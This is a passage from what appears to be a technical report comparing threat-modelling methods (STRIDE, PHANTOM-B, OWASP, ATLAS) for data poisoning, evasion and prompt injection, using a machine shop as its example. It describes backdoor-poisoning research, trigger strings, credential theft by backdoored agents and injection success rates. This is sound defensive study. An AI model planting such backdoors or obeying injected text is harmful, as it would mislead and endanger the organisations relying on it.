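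In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data take effect. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small language model from China, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect.

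Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each one contains both the number task and the name Michael, so either could account for the hidden trait. Training tends to link the trait to the task, which is the larger feature, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the symbols above, it is:

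*S* = 1 / (1 + *k*/*m* + *k*/(*a* + *qn*))

Here *S* is the share of the planted trait that appears when the trigger is present, *m* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the number of clean ones. The value *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the trigger (*k*) and to the task (*a*). With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (*k* = 1,500 and *a* = 50), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *S* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises *S* to 0.76.

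The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The patch made the model misread other digits as 7 only 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

The researchers built these small models and datasets for the purpose. The clean data usually has to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. The formula also doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples can work alone, as 50,000 did with another model. However, Pallakonda and colleagues found a related pattern. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without their trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when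 poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

A team could therefore create the backdoor itself if it tests a supplier's data separately, finds no effect and then mixes that data with its own clean data. Inspecting the examples may not help either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

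### Evasion changes the input and leaves the model alone

Researchers usually write evasion as a search for a small change to one input:

Find *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

This time *δ* is a change to one input rather than to training examples. Here *x* is the original input, such as a photograph, and *f*(*x*) is the model's answer. The size of the change is ‖*δ*‖, and *ε* is the largest size allowed. One common measure of size is the biggest change to any single pixel, and another combines the changes across the whole image. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, *y*, replaces the first condition with *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*.

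In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can calculate which changes to an input will most affect the model's answer. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and observe the answers. NIST says that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some attackers need none because they develop the change on a similar model of their own. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it.

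Attackers can also change the physical object. In one experiment that NIST cites, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs that made a classifier misread them. Such a change must keep working as the distance, angle and light vary, so it is harder to design than a change to a digital file. For the machine shop's crack detector, the equivalent would be marks on the surface of a part.

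Real attackers often use much simpler methods. NIST reports a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed inputs to human analysts when it was uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these inputs, and the attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimisation. The identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020. In some of them, people wore masks or held up videos of someone else.

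These cases suggest that *ε* is mainly a convenience that lets researchers compare attacks and defences on equal terms. A real attacker can make any change that nobody checks for, so the change doesn't need to be small if no person looks at the shop's photographs.

### Why prompt injection and planted documents need no retraining

A language model's answer can be written as *f*(*θ*, *s*, *u*, *r*), where *θ* is the model's weights, *s* is the developer's instructions, *u* is the user's question, and *r* is any other text the system supplies, such as retrieved passages, web pages and tool output. An attacker can change *θ* through poisoning or *r* through indirect prompt injection.

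Training has already taught the model to follow instructions, and the model doesn't reliably distinguish those in *r* from those in *s*. An attacker can therefore steer it without access to the weights *θ* or control of the training data or labels. They only need to write something that the system will read, and a single document may be enough.

An attack through a retrieval store works only if the search selects the planted document when a user asks a relevant question, and the selected passage changes the answer. Retrieval generally favours passages that resemble the question, so knowing what users ask helps the attacker more than knowing which model the company runs.

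A planted document can steer a model with false information alone, without containing an instruction. Suppose someone adds a data sheet to the shop's file store that gives the wrong hardening temperature for a steel. The chatbot retrieves the sheet and repeats the number, as its designers intended it to do with any data sheet. A filter that looks for hidden commands wouldn't flag the sheet, because it contains none.

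The effect starts as soon as the document is searchable and normally ends when someone deletes it. However, deletion can't recall an email that the model has already sent, or remove any false information that an agent has copied into its memory. If the company later fine-tunes on saved conversations, the planted text can enter the training data, and the attack on *r* becomes poisoning.

Attackers can also combine poisoning with planted content. Hu and colleagues tested a second trigger, a rare string of symbols that the attacker places in text the agent will read. It worked on only 10.5% of prompts with the largest model, far less than the folder path. But a page with this trigger doesn't need to contain any instruction that a filter could catch. Pallakonda and colleagues similarly point out that a defender can't remove their date trigger from the input without knowing what it is.

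### What to record about each attack

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) adds practical details such as whether the attacker trains the model or only supplies data, how much data they must poison, and whether the effect persists after further training. A threat model can describe poisoning, evasion and prompt injection with six attributes. The table lists them for three attacks on the machine shop.

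| Attribute | Backdoor in the crack detector | Altered photograph | Planted document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry point | Labelling contractor | Photograph sent for inspection | File store that the chatbot searches |
| Timing | Before training, with an effect after release | At the time of use | Any time before a user asks |
| Knowledge | What the detector is for | Answers to test queries, or a similar model | What users are likely to ask |
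| Amount of data controlled | Perhaps a few hundred examples | One image | One document |
| Goal | Pass any cracked part that carries a certain mark | Pass one cracked part | Send a customer's drawing to an outsider |
| How the effect would be noticed | Tests on parts that carry the mark | A person inspects the part itself | A log that links the email to the document |

The team should record the amount of data as both a number of examples and a percentage, and note what other data it will use in the same training run. The last attribute needs particular care because the usual checks can miss a backdoor. Benchmark scores did not reveal the one that Hu and colleagues planted. In the main tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, the theft of credentials was visible in the agents' tool calls, but the replies never mentioned it, so a user who read only the replies would have had no reason to suspect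 anything.

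## Does STRIDE find manipulated data?

A team that uses STRIDE in the standard way will probably notice that someone could alter a stored training dataset, but it can easily miss the risk that a properly identified and authorized supplier sends bad data. Several researchers have adapted STRIDE for machine learning. Most of their versions cover this risk, mainly because they list poisoning as a threat in advance.

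### Which threats go with which element

Microsoft's trainers used to give teams a diagram and ask them to brainstorm threats. According to Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007), this worked much better with some structure. The structure they adopted, known as STRIDE-per-element, is the chart that Hernan and colleagues published:

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
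| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External entity | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* explains the gaps. A data store runs with no privileges, so an attacker can't elevate them. An external entity could be anything, including a person, and tampering with a person doesn't make much sense. But an attacker can impersonate a person, and a person can deny having done something. The post also adds repudiation for data stores, because an attacker might flood a log to hide an action.

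The method identifies many threats. A tiny diagram in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* has at least 18, most of which turn out not to matter. Microsoft accepted this because people with little training could still produce a competent threat model.

### A training pipeline, element by element

If the machine shop trains its crack detector on photographs from a single photo agency, the diagram has one external entity (the agency), three processes (collection, labelling and training), two data stores (the dataset and the weights) and five flows between them. The team therefore gets 2 + 18 + 6 + 15 = 41 questions from the chart.

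Several of these lead to manipulated data:

- Someone with access to the dataset could swap photographs or change labels (tampering with a data store).
- Someone could alter photographs on their way from the agency (tampering with a data flow).
- An outsider could send photographs in the agency's name (spoofing an external entity).
- Someone could change the training code so that it plants a backdoor (tampering with a process).

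Ordinary security has defences against all four, such as file permissions, hashes, digital signatures and a proper login for the agency.

Now suppose that the agency itself is dishonest and sends a few hundred altered photographs through its usual account. The team's two questions about the agency are whether it is the real sender and whether it could deny sending the photographs. It is the real sender, and it could not deny sending them because the shop keeps a signed record of each delivery. Nobody alters the photographs on the way, the collection program works as intended, and the agency does only what it has permission to do. The dataset holds exactly what the shop accepted. A team could therefore answer all 41 questions truthfully and still train on poisoned data.

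Beyer (2026) makes a more general version of this criticism in *TRACE*, arguing that STRIDE concentrates on people who exceed their permissions and has little to offer on people who use their permissions to cause harm. Beyer developed TRACE, a threat modelling method, through security work in the cryptocurrency sector, but intends it for any organisation that spreads authority across many people, suppliers and outside services. In such organisations, Beyer considers harm by people acting within their permissions the dominant risk. Beyer supports the argument with examples and leaves testing for later. TRACE keeps STRIDE as a way to generate threats, so Beyer evidently thinks the gap can be filled.

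The chart covers the dishonest agency only if "tampering" includes improper changes by people who are allowed to change the data. Hernan and colleagues define integrity, the property that tampering violates, as data being changed only "in appropriate ways by appropriate people". The agency is an appropriate party, but poisoning is not an appropriate way to change a dataset, so a team that reads the whole definition should catch the threat. The team will miss it if they check only who has permission.

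### How a team can recover the threat

A defender of STRIDE could reply that the team used its diagram badly. The diagram should show a trust boundary where the agency's photographs enter the shop. Hernan and colleagues define a trust boundary as one where "you don't trust what's on the other side", so the team should ask what harmful content could cross it, whoever put it there.

This reply treats the letters as prompts rather than strict categories, which is close to their original purpose. Packt's *STRIDE*, a chapter from Shostack's textbook, calls STRIDE a mnemonic for identifying the attacks that software tends to face. The word "tampering" is useful if it makes someone think of a dishonest supplier, even if poisoning by an authorised supplier doesn't quite fit the definition. Microsoft's 2007 posts support both uses. One emphasises putting each threat in the right category, because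 the category suggests a remedy, and another recommends the chart as a guide for brainstorming.

Hernan and colleagues give an example that fits the reply. In their system for collecting sales data, a salesperson who wants to win a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales twice. This is bad data from an authorised source, because the salesperson is who they claim to be and is allowed to submit sales. However, Hernan and colleagues missed the threat when they went through the diagram. They found it afterwards, using a prepared list of questions about tampering with data flows, one of which concerned replayed messages. They comment that even experienced security staff could easily overlook the attack. STRIDE's tampering category led them to the threat only with the help of a much more specific prompt.

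A team can also change the chart. Shostack wrote in 2008 that other organisations might extend it, and suggested that "information disclosure by external entity" would describe some privacy problems. An equally small addition, "tampering by external entity", would put the dishonest agency on the team's list.

Prompts are less useful to people who have never heard of the attack. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Shostack doubts that analysts using STRIDE would discover evasion without special training. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) describes the letters as guide words but concludes that STRIDE does not handle machine learning risks well. These are opinions rather than test results, but Shostack's carries weight because he is STRIDE's best-known teacher.

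### Microsoft's first adaptation

Microsoft published its own supplement for machine learning before language models were widely used. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. Knowing who sent the photographs then doesn't show that they can be trusted, so the team has to explain how it would detect bad data and recover from it.

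The guidance turns this into questions for a security review. Who can contribute to the training data? How would the team know if someone poisoned it? Could the team trace a bad example to the point where it entered the dataset, and go back to an earlier version of the model? How would the team attack its own data sources if it wanted to harm a competitor?

In one example, a company trains a model on oil prices from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the prices. The website is genuine and its owner is honest, but the model still learns from false data.

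The guidance is organised around a companion list, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which contains 11 deliberate attacks and 6 unintentional failures. For each attack, the list states whether the attacker has to break a traditional access rule. For example, it says an attacker needs no special privileges to add noise to an X-ray so that a model reads a normal scan as abnormal. In the 2020 review, Shostack drew a rough diagram of such a system and disagreed, because the attacker would have to put the altered image back into the hospital's image store, which requires permission to write there. Shostack counts this as ordinary tampering and thinks a diagram would have made that clear.

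Marshall and colleagues present their advice as a change in how teams view trust boundaries. Shostack found this puzzling because it seemed to mean drawing all the boundaries, including those around training data. His objection is fair, but the advice still adds to the standard chart, which alone would lead many teams to ask only whether the provider is genuine.

Shostack also worried that review questions encourage teams to leave threat modelling until just before release, and proposed asking about the future instead, such as what the team will do to bring in each new data source. That question would prompt the machine shop to discuss the photo agency before the first photograph arrived. The review left open whether to treat the new attacks as kinds of STRIDE threat or list them separately. In a later post, Shostack + Friends Blog favours extending STRIDE for teams that train language models,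 with help from the Berryville Institute's list of risks.

### Starting from the assets

Asset-centred threat modelling begins with the things worth protecting and asks how each could fail. Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, applied this idea to machine learning in 2021. Their method has four main steps:

1. The analyst starts with six security properties, redefined for machine learning. Availability, for instance, means that the model produces useful outputs that are clearly different from random noise.
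2. The analyst lists the data assets at each stage of the model's life, such as raw data, labelled data, validation data and the model's outputs.
3. For each asset, the analyst looks up how it can fail. Labelled data fails if someone removes enough examples, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels.
4. The analyst works out which property each failure violates, and the property gives the STRIDE threat. Changed labels violate integrity, so the threat is tampering. The analyst then checks whether an attacker could really carry it out in this system.

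This method is better suited to poisoning than the standard chart, because the analyst asks what would make the data bad before asking who is allowed to touch it. It also covers dishonest suppliers. Mauri and Damiani describe companies that deliberately release biased data in the hope that competitors will train on it. But their definition of integrity mentions only changes by "unauthorized third parties", and their general table does not list tampering as a threat to raw data. The table instead puts the attack under spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst who uses only the definitions, without reading the table's description of known attacks, may therefore miss the dishonest supplier.

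Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures for Light-source, a European renewable energy company. Sensors at power stations send data to data loggers, which sign the readings. The company labels the readings on its own platform and then sends the training data to an outside machine-learning platform.

For this training data, the method identified spoofing and tampering. Mauri and Damiani divided tampering into adding false readings from outside and changing the labels on real readings. The analyst could rule out false readings from outside because the loggers sign their readings, but couldn't rule out changed labels because the company adds the labels after the signing. This result is useful because a team that saw signed data in its diagram might have considered the whole flow safe. A signature also can't show that a reading was true, but Mauri and Damiani's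 simplified account of tampering doesn't include a genuine sensor that sends false readings.

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, point out that this method relies on matching assets to threats by hand, and that its evaluation consisted of one case without any users. They built a tool called ThreatFinderAI to do the matching. The user draws the system with symbols for 72 kinds of AI asset, and the tool looks up threats to those assets in existing attack catalogues. If the drawing contains training data from an untrusted source, for example, the tool can suggest poisoning. The user then decides which suggestions apply, selects defences and, if necessary, estimates the remaining financial risk.

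The tool's instructions also tell users to draw the collection of training data even when they use a pre-trained model and never see that data. To test the tool, von der Assen and colleagues asked participants to recreate a threat model that experts had made for a healthcare platform. They report that the tool helped but acknowledge that nobody could prove the experts' model was complete.

### A second method called STRIDE-AI

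*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) uses the same name for a separate method and does not cite Mauri and Damiani. It gives each letter of STRIDE a new meaning for AI. Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, tampering becomes poisoning, repudiation becomes losing records of where an output came from, and information disclosure becomes recovering training data from a model. Denial of service covers inputs that use up computing power, and elevation of privilege covers getting past a model's safety training.

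The team first maps the flow of data from collection to use and marks "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries". It then considers the six threats at each boundary, draws attack trees, and chooses defences according to a risk score. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do not define a probabilistic trust boundary or explain what a team should do differently there. The term presumably refers to a point where data meets a model whose response is uncertain. The new meanings of the STRIDE letters are more helpful, because anyone who considers tampering will see the word "poisoning".

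The scoring partly undoes this benefit. A team rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, and a score of 5 or less counts as low. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use the poisoning of a model's weights as their example of likelihood 1, so it scores only 5 even with the worst possible impact. A team that gave poisoned training data the same likelihood would find the threat and then rate it low.

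Their case study was a chatbot that read customer emails, built on one of Meta's small Llama models. They wrote 50 attack prompts and ran each three times. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first, and 15% after they removed markup from retrieved documents and put tags around the emails to mark them as content. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the rate fell from 75% to 10%. The case study covers prompt injection and jailbreaks but not poisoning. The results are stronger evidence for the two defences than for the method, since any team that already knew about prompt injection could have tried those defences.

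### Pedestrian detection

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied STRIDE to a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. The system's diagram had two external entities (a source of images and a supplier of pre-trained models), four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. Zhang and colleagues considered all six threats for every element, including those that the standard chart leaves out, which gave them 96 ratings of likelihood instead of 58.

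Of the 38 additional ratings, 31 were low, but two were among the only six high ratings in the whole analysis. One was tampering at the image source, which the standard chart leaves out because the source is an external entity. The other was spoofing of the data flow that brings the images in. Tampering at the model supplier, also missing from the standard chart, was rated medium.

This suggests that tampering is worth adding for external entities, and that a team could leave most of the other gaps unfilled. However, the ratings are the researchers' own judgements. A data scientist also joined the sessions to identify weaknesses specific to machine learning, so the group already knew about poisoning. The study does not show that the extra questions would have led other people to identify it.

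### A language model in healthcare

Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), analysed a design for a chatbot that answers medical questions using patients' records. They used the standard STRIDE chart, with repudiation added for data stores. This gives 167 questions for the design's five external entities, 33 data flows, seven processes and four data stores. They also drew eight trust boundaries and published their results for one element of each type.

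The analysis found prompt injection in two places, the flow from the user to the web application and the language model itself. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider it useful to list the threat twice because the defences differ. A security team can filter the incoming text, and data scientists can train the model to reject harmful prompts. They also found that an attacker could put instructions into an outside source of medical knowledge. However, they identified threats mainly from existing lists of attacks on AI systems, so STRIDE mostly served to connect known attacks to parts of the diagram.

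They did not analyse poisoned training data. The model comes from an outside repository, which they drew as an external entity and examined only for spoofing and repudiation. They left tampering to the service agreement with the supplier. Such an agreement may determine who pays for the damage, but the hospital can't use it to find out whether the model has a backdoor. Their published analysis has the same gap that appeared with the machine shop's photo agency, even though they knew about poisoning and named it as a limitation.

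The choice of symbol also affected which threats Nagaraja and Bahsi considered. They drew the language model as a process because the hospital would run its own copy, so they considered all six threats to it. If the hospital had called the supplier's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. The risk of poisoned training data would be the same in both cases, but the hospital would have less control over the supplier's model than over its own copy.

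### One attack under several letters

Researchers often disagree about where an attack belongs in STRIDE:

| Attack | Category | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned training data | Tampering | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
| | Spoofing and tampering | Mauri and Damiani, for labelled data |
| | Spoofing | Zhang and colleagues |
| | Denial of service, if the aim is to ruin the whole dataset | Marshall and colleagues |
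| Input altered at the time of use | Elevation of privilege, if the attacker wants a particular answer | Marshall and colleagues |
| | Tampering | Shostack + Friends Blog |
| | Spoofing | Zhang and colleagues |
| Prompt injection | Tampering | Nagaraja and Bahsi |
| | Elevation of privilege | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |

Once a team has found a threat, the disagreement does little harm. Hernan and colleagues faced the same problem with ordinary software. They classified removing a name from a list as tampering, admitted that it could equally be denial of service, and advised readers not to "get too hung up over the terminology".

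The category matters more when a team uses it to choose a defence. Authentication is the usual defence against spoofing, but the dishonest photo agency can log in with its real account. Hashes and signatures are the usual defences against tampering, but the agency can sign the altered photographs. Although Zhang and colleagues classified poisoning mainly as spoofing, their defences include checking the content of incoming data and comparing it with verified clean examples.

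The category can also determine whether a team considers the threat at all. A team that thinks of poisoning only as tampering and follows the standard chart will not look for poisoning when it examines a supplier. It is safer to write the threat as a sentence, such as "the photo agency sends altered photographs through its normal account", and then choose a defence that would stop it.

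## Do methods written for AI systems find more?

Methods written for AI systems cover attacks that a team using STRIDE can miss, but most only name the attacks and leave the team to work out whether they apply. One exception is the OWASP AI Exchange, which includes a question that would lead the machine shop directly to its dishonest photo agency. Shostack's own method, PHANTOM-B, is much quicker to use but leaves out threats to organisations that train models.

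### PHANTOM-B

Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 as a counterpart to STRIDE for language models. Its name is an acronym of eight threats. For each language model in the diagram, the team considers how each threat could occur there:

| Threat | What the team considers | Example at the machine shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | How could someone get instructions into what the model reads? | A customer hides an instruction in an uploaded drawing |
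| Hallucination | What if the model makes more false statements than expected? | The chatbot invents a hardening temperature |
| Anthropomorphization | Are people treating the model as a person? | Developers tell the chatbot to keep drawings secret and trust it to obey |
| Non-explainability | Who will need a reason for an output? | A customer asks why the chatbot rejected a design |
| Training issues | What if the training data is bad, by accident or on purpose? | The supplier's model learned from planted documents |
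| Over-reliance | What can the model decide or do without a check? | The chatbot sends an order to the workshop and nobody reviews it |
| Missing security engineering | Did the team do the ordinary security work? | Any member of staff can open any drawing |
| Biases | Which biases does the model have, and are they acceptable here? | A model that sorts job applications favours men |

Only prompt injection and training issues concern data manipulation. Hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, over-reliance and bias can cause harm without an attacker, and few teams would look for them with STRIDE. "Missing security engineering" is a catch-all category for which the team would mostly go back to its other methods.

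Shostack's prompts include anthropomorphization because people who think of a model as a person expect guilt or remorse to restrain it. An instruction such as "do not do X" might make X more likely, although Shostack does not test this. Non-explainability is a problem even when a model gives reasons for its answer, because it generates a plausible explanation instead of reporting what actually produced the answer.

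The white paper's example of prompt injection is an expense claim with a note attached. The note is a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve claims that broke the rules than to argue about them. The note contains no command, but Shostack expects a 2026 model with no other controls to approve the claim.

PHANTOM-B covers only part of the system in the white paper's diagram. The system's owner downloads model weights from Hugging Face and runs them behind a front end that a client company uses. The team applies PHANTOM-B to the front end and the program that runs the model, and STRIDE to the whole system. Shostack compares PHANTOM-B to a fixed-focal-length lens, which does one job better than a zoom.

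Shostack also left out defences because other guides cover them and because they change faster than the threats. As with STRIDE, the eight names are prompts for thinking about threats rather than strict categories.

In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack says that a team can apply PHANTOM-B to any language-model system in under an hour, and that large cloud companies and banks helped to develop and validate it. Shostack doesn't report any trial that compares teams using PHANTOM-B with teams using something else, so it is easier to believe that the method is fast than that it covers threats well.

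### Organisations that train on their own data

PHANTOM-B is for those who call a language model, including organisations that run the model on their own hardware. The white paper does not cover threats to those who train a model.

This makes the prompt "training issues" less useful to an organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own controlled drawings. A caller can use the prompt when choosing a model, but this organisation assembled the training data itself and needs to know who supplied and labelled each example, who can change the stored dataset and who can read it. A determined team could interpret the prompt broadly enough to cover all this, but it would have to think of the labelling contractor and the training code without help from the white paper.

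Shostack would presumably answer that STRIDE covers the rest of the diagram, and it does cover theft of the dataset or the weights. But the standard STRIDE chart has no question about tampering by an external entity, and PHANTOM-B doesn't extend to the data that an organisation collects for training. A team could use both methods exactly as written and still accept poisoned photographs from the agency. PHANTOM-B doesn't apply to the shop's crack detector in any case, because the detector isn't a language model.

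### Catalogues of risks and attacks

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning wrote its 2020 architectural risk analysis for the people PHANTOM-B leaves out. The analysis divides a general diagram of a machine-learning system into nine components and lists 78 risks to them. It picks a top ten from the 78 and adds ten risks to the system as a whole. Data poisoning is the first risk listed for the dataset. The institute's later analysis, which McGraw presented and which lists 81 risks, takes a similar approach to language models.

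Shostack + Associates' *Threat Model Thursday* reviewed the 2020 analysis and found it hard to use. Some risks overlap, such as raw data confidentiality and raw data storage. The list also mixes attacks with failures and the legal consequences of failures. It labels tampering with input data "trustworthiness", a term few people would think to look up. Shostack concluded that the document was more useful as an analysis than as a tool for doing one. But unlike a plain list, it ties each risk to a component, so a team can read the entries for the dataset while looking at its own dataset.

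The US research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer systems. Tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques are ways to achieve them. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, version 5.1.0 (November 2025) had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies. The catalogue has since grown. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies helped add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for agents and language models, and that MITRE now releases updates monthly.

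ATLAS has one technique for poisoning training data and another for publishing poisoned datasets. The second is close to what the photo agency does, though the agency delivers its photographs under a contract rather than publishing them. The shop wouldn't learn from either entry that it should examine the agency, because ATLAS describes attacks but contains no questions about a particular system.

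A team can at least shorten the list by using the filter on the ATLAS website, which now grades each technique by the evidence behind it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting. An ordinary company might reasonably set such techniques aside for now, but a company with controlled drawings should be more careful, since its attackers may include governments with their own research laboratories.

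NIST's taxonomy, another reference work, is the source of many of the definitions of poisoning and evasion used so far. Its March 2025 edition, AI 100-2 E2025, sorts attacks by the type of model, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One of those capabilities is control of training data, whether the attacker broke in or had permission, so the category covers the photo agency without a separate entry for suppliers.

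Vassilev and colleagues intend the taxonomy to provide a common language for other standards and future practice guides. Vassilev said in a presentation that the 2025 edition added an index so that people could refer to individual attacks and build products that check compliance. This helps people who are writing a method or a contract, but a team working from a diagram gets precise names for attacks and no procedure for finding them.

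### OWASP's two lists

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, runs two AI projects. The OWASP AI Exchange is a 384-page guide to threats and defences for every kind of AI. The GenAI Security Project publishes a much shorter Top 10 for applications that use language models.

The AI Exchange has a decision tree in which each answer leads to particular threats. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* includes these questions:

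- *Who trains or fine-tunes the model?* If a supplier does, the team should consider a poisoned model. If the team does, it should consider poisoning inside its own development environment and poisoned data from a third party.
- *Does the model classify things?* If so, the team should consider evasion.
- *Does the system add stored or retrieved data to the model's input?* If so, the team should consider manipulation of that data. If an attacker could have written some of it, the team should also consider indirect prompt injection.

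The machine shop trains its own crack detector, so its answer to the first question leads the team to consider poisoned data from a third party, most obviously the photo agency. The team also considers altered photographs, because the detector classifies parts, and planted documents, because the shop's chatbot retrieves customers' files. The team finds all three attacks without having to remember them.

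The detailed pages cover more. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* describes several ways data can be poisoned, including changes in storage, in transit and at the supplier, and notes that an insider could use several of them. In one example, a malicious supplier poisons data that another organisation later obtains for training.

For retrieval, the Exchange has teams check whether anyone other than trusted engineers can add, edit or influence the documents, and what else can write to the search index. An attacker who has access to the index, or who forges a document's date or source, can change which passages the model receives without touching any document, so a team that protected only the file store would miss both attacks.

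The Exchange also encourages teams to drop threats that don't matter to them, which can go wrong in an export-sensitive system. In one example, a company worries only about leaks and its agent has no way to send data to an attacker, so the Exchange says the company need not treat the risk of indirect prompt injection. But if a planted instruction made the shop's chatbot show a controlled drawing to a foreign employee, the shop could breach export law even though nothing had left the building.

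Some of the Exchange's defences also lag behind the research. It recommends adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them. Experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may not work and can even strengthen a backdoor.

The Top 10 is easier to read but does less. SC Media reports that the August 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) third. Data and model poisoning is fifth, and weaknesses in the stores that retrieval systems search are ninth. Invicti, a security company, notes that poisoning was fourth in the 2025 edition and that the poisoning entry now also covers subverted fine-tuning.

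The ranking combines a vote by practitioners with thousands of recorded incidents, and the two sometimes give different results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the list on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can count the attacks that were prevented. An industry-wide ranking is also a poor guide to the risks at one company. Poisoning may deserve fifth place for companies that mostly call a supplier's model and still be the main worry for one that fine-tunes on customers' files.

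OWASP's AI Exchange describes the Top 10 as a deliberately incomplete way to gain quick awareness.

### How the methods compare

The white paper's comparison includes two more methods. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) maps risks onto the parts of an AI system, and Shostack considers it best suited to engineers who work on language models. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes MAESTRO for systems of AI agents. MAESTRO's users divide a system into seven layers and look for threats within and between them.

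In the table below, "prompts" means the method includes a question about the team's own system that leads to the attack. "Lists" means it names or describes the attack but leaves the team to connect it to the diagram. "Misses" means it does neither. The effort ratings are Shostack's, with effort to learn first and effort to use second. Shostack did not rate NIST's taxonomy or Berryville's 2020 analysis. The last three rows have dashes because Shostack's brief entries don't show how those methods treat each attack.

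| Method | Intended user | Effort (learn / use) | Poisoning by an outsider | Poisoning by an authorised supplier | Evasion | Planted retrieval content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHANTOM-B | Callers of language models | Low / low | Prompts, for a supplier's model | Misses | Misses | Prompts for hidden instructions, misses false facts |
| Berryville, 2020 | Machine-learning and security engineers | Not rated | Lists | Lists | Lists | Misses |
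| MITRE ATLAS | Defenders of AI systems | High / high | Lists | Lists | Lists | Lists |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Designers, operators and managers of AI | Not rated | Lists | Lists | Lists | Lists |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Security and engineering staff | Medium / medium | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts |
| OWASP Top 10, 2026 | Developers and security teams | Low / medium | Lists | Lists | Misses | Lists |
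| Berryville, language models | Trainers of language models | High / high | – | – | – | – |
| Google SAIF | Language-model engineers | Medium / low | – | – | – | – |
| MAESTRO | Builders of AI agents | Very high / high | – | – | – | – |

Some of the misses are deliberate. PHANTOM-B and the Top 10 are about language models, so a marked part that fools a crack detector is largely outside their scope. Berryville's 2020 analysis came out before companies commonly connected language models to their document stores.

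Shostack's effort ratings deserve some caution, because the white paper doesn't explain how Shostack arrived at them. PHANTOM-B is the only method rated low for both kinds of effort. MAESTRO is rated very high, with a footnote that it does not use the Four Question Framework, which is Shostack's own. Shostack describes the AI Exchange as best for data scientists, while OWASP says it is also for security, privacy, engineering, testing and governance staff. Shostack does recommend trying PHANTOM-B before deciding, and presents the table as a guide to alternatives.

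### Is the detail worth the effort?

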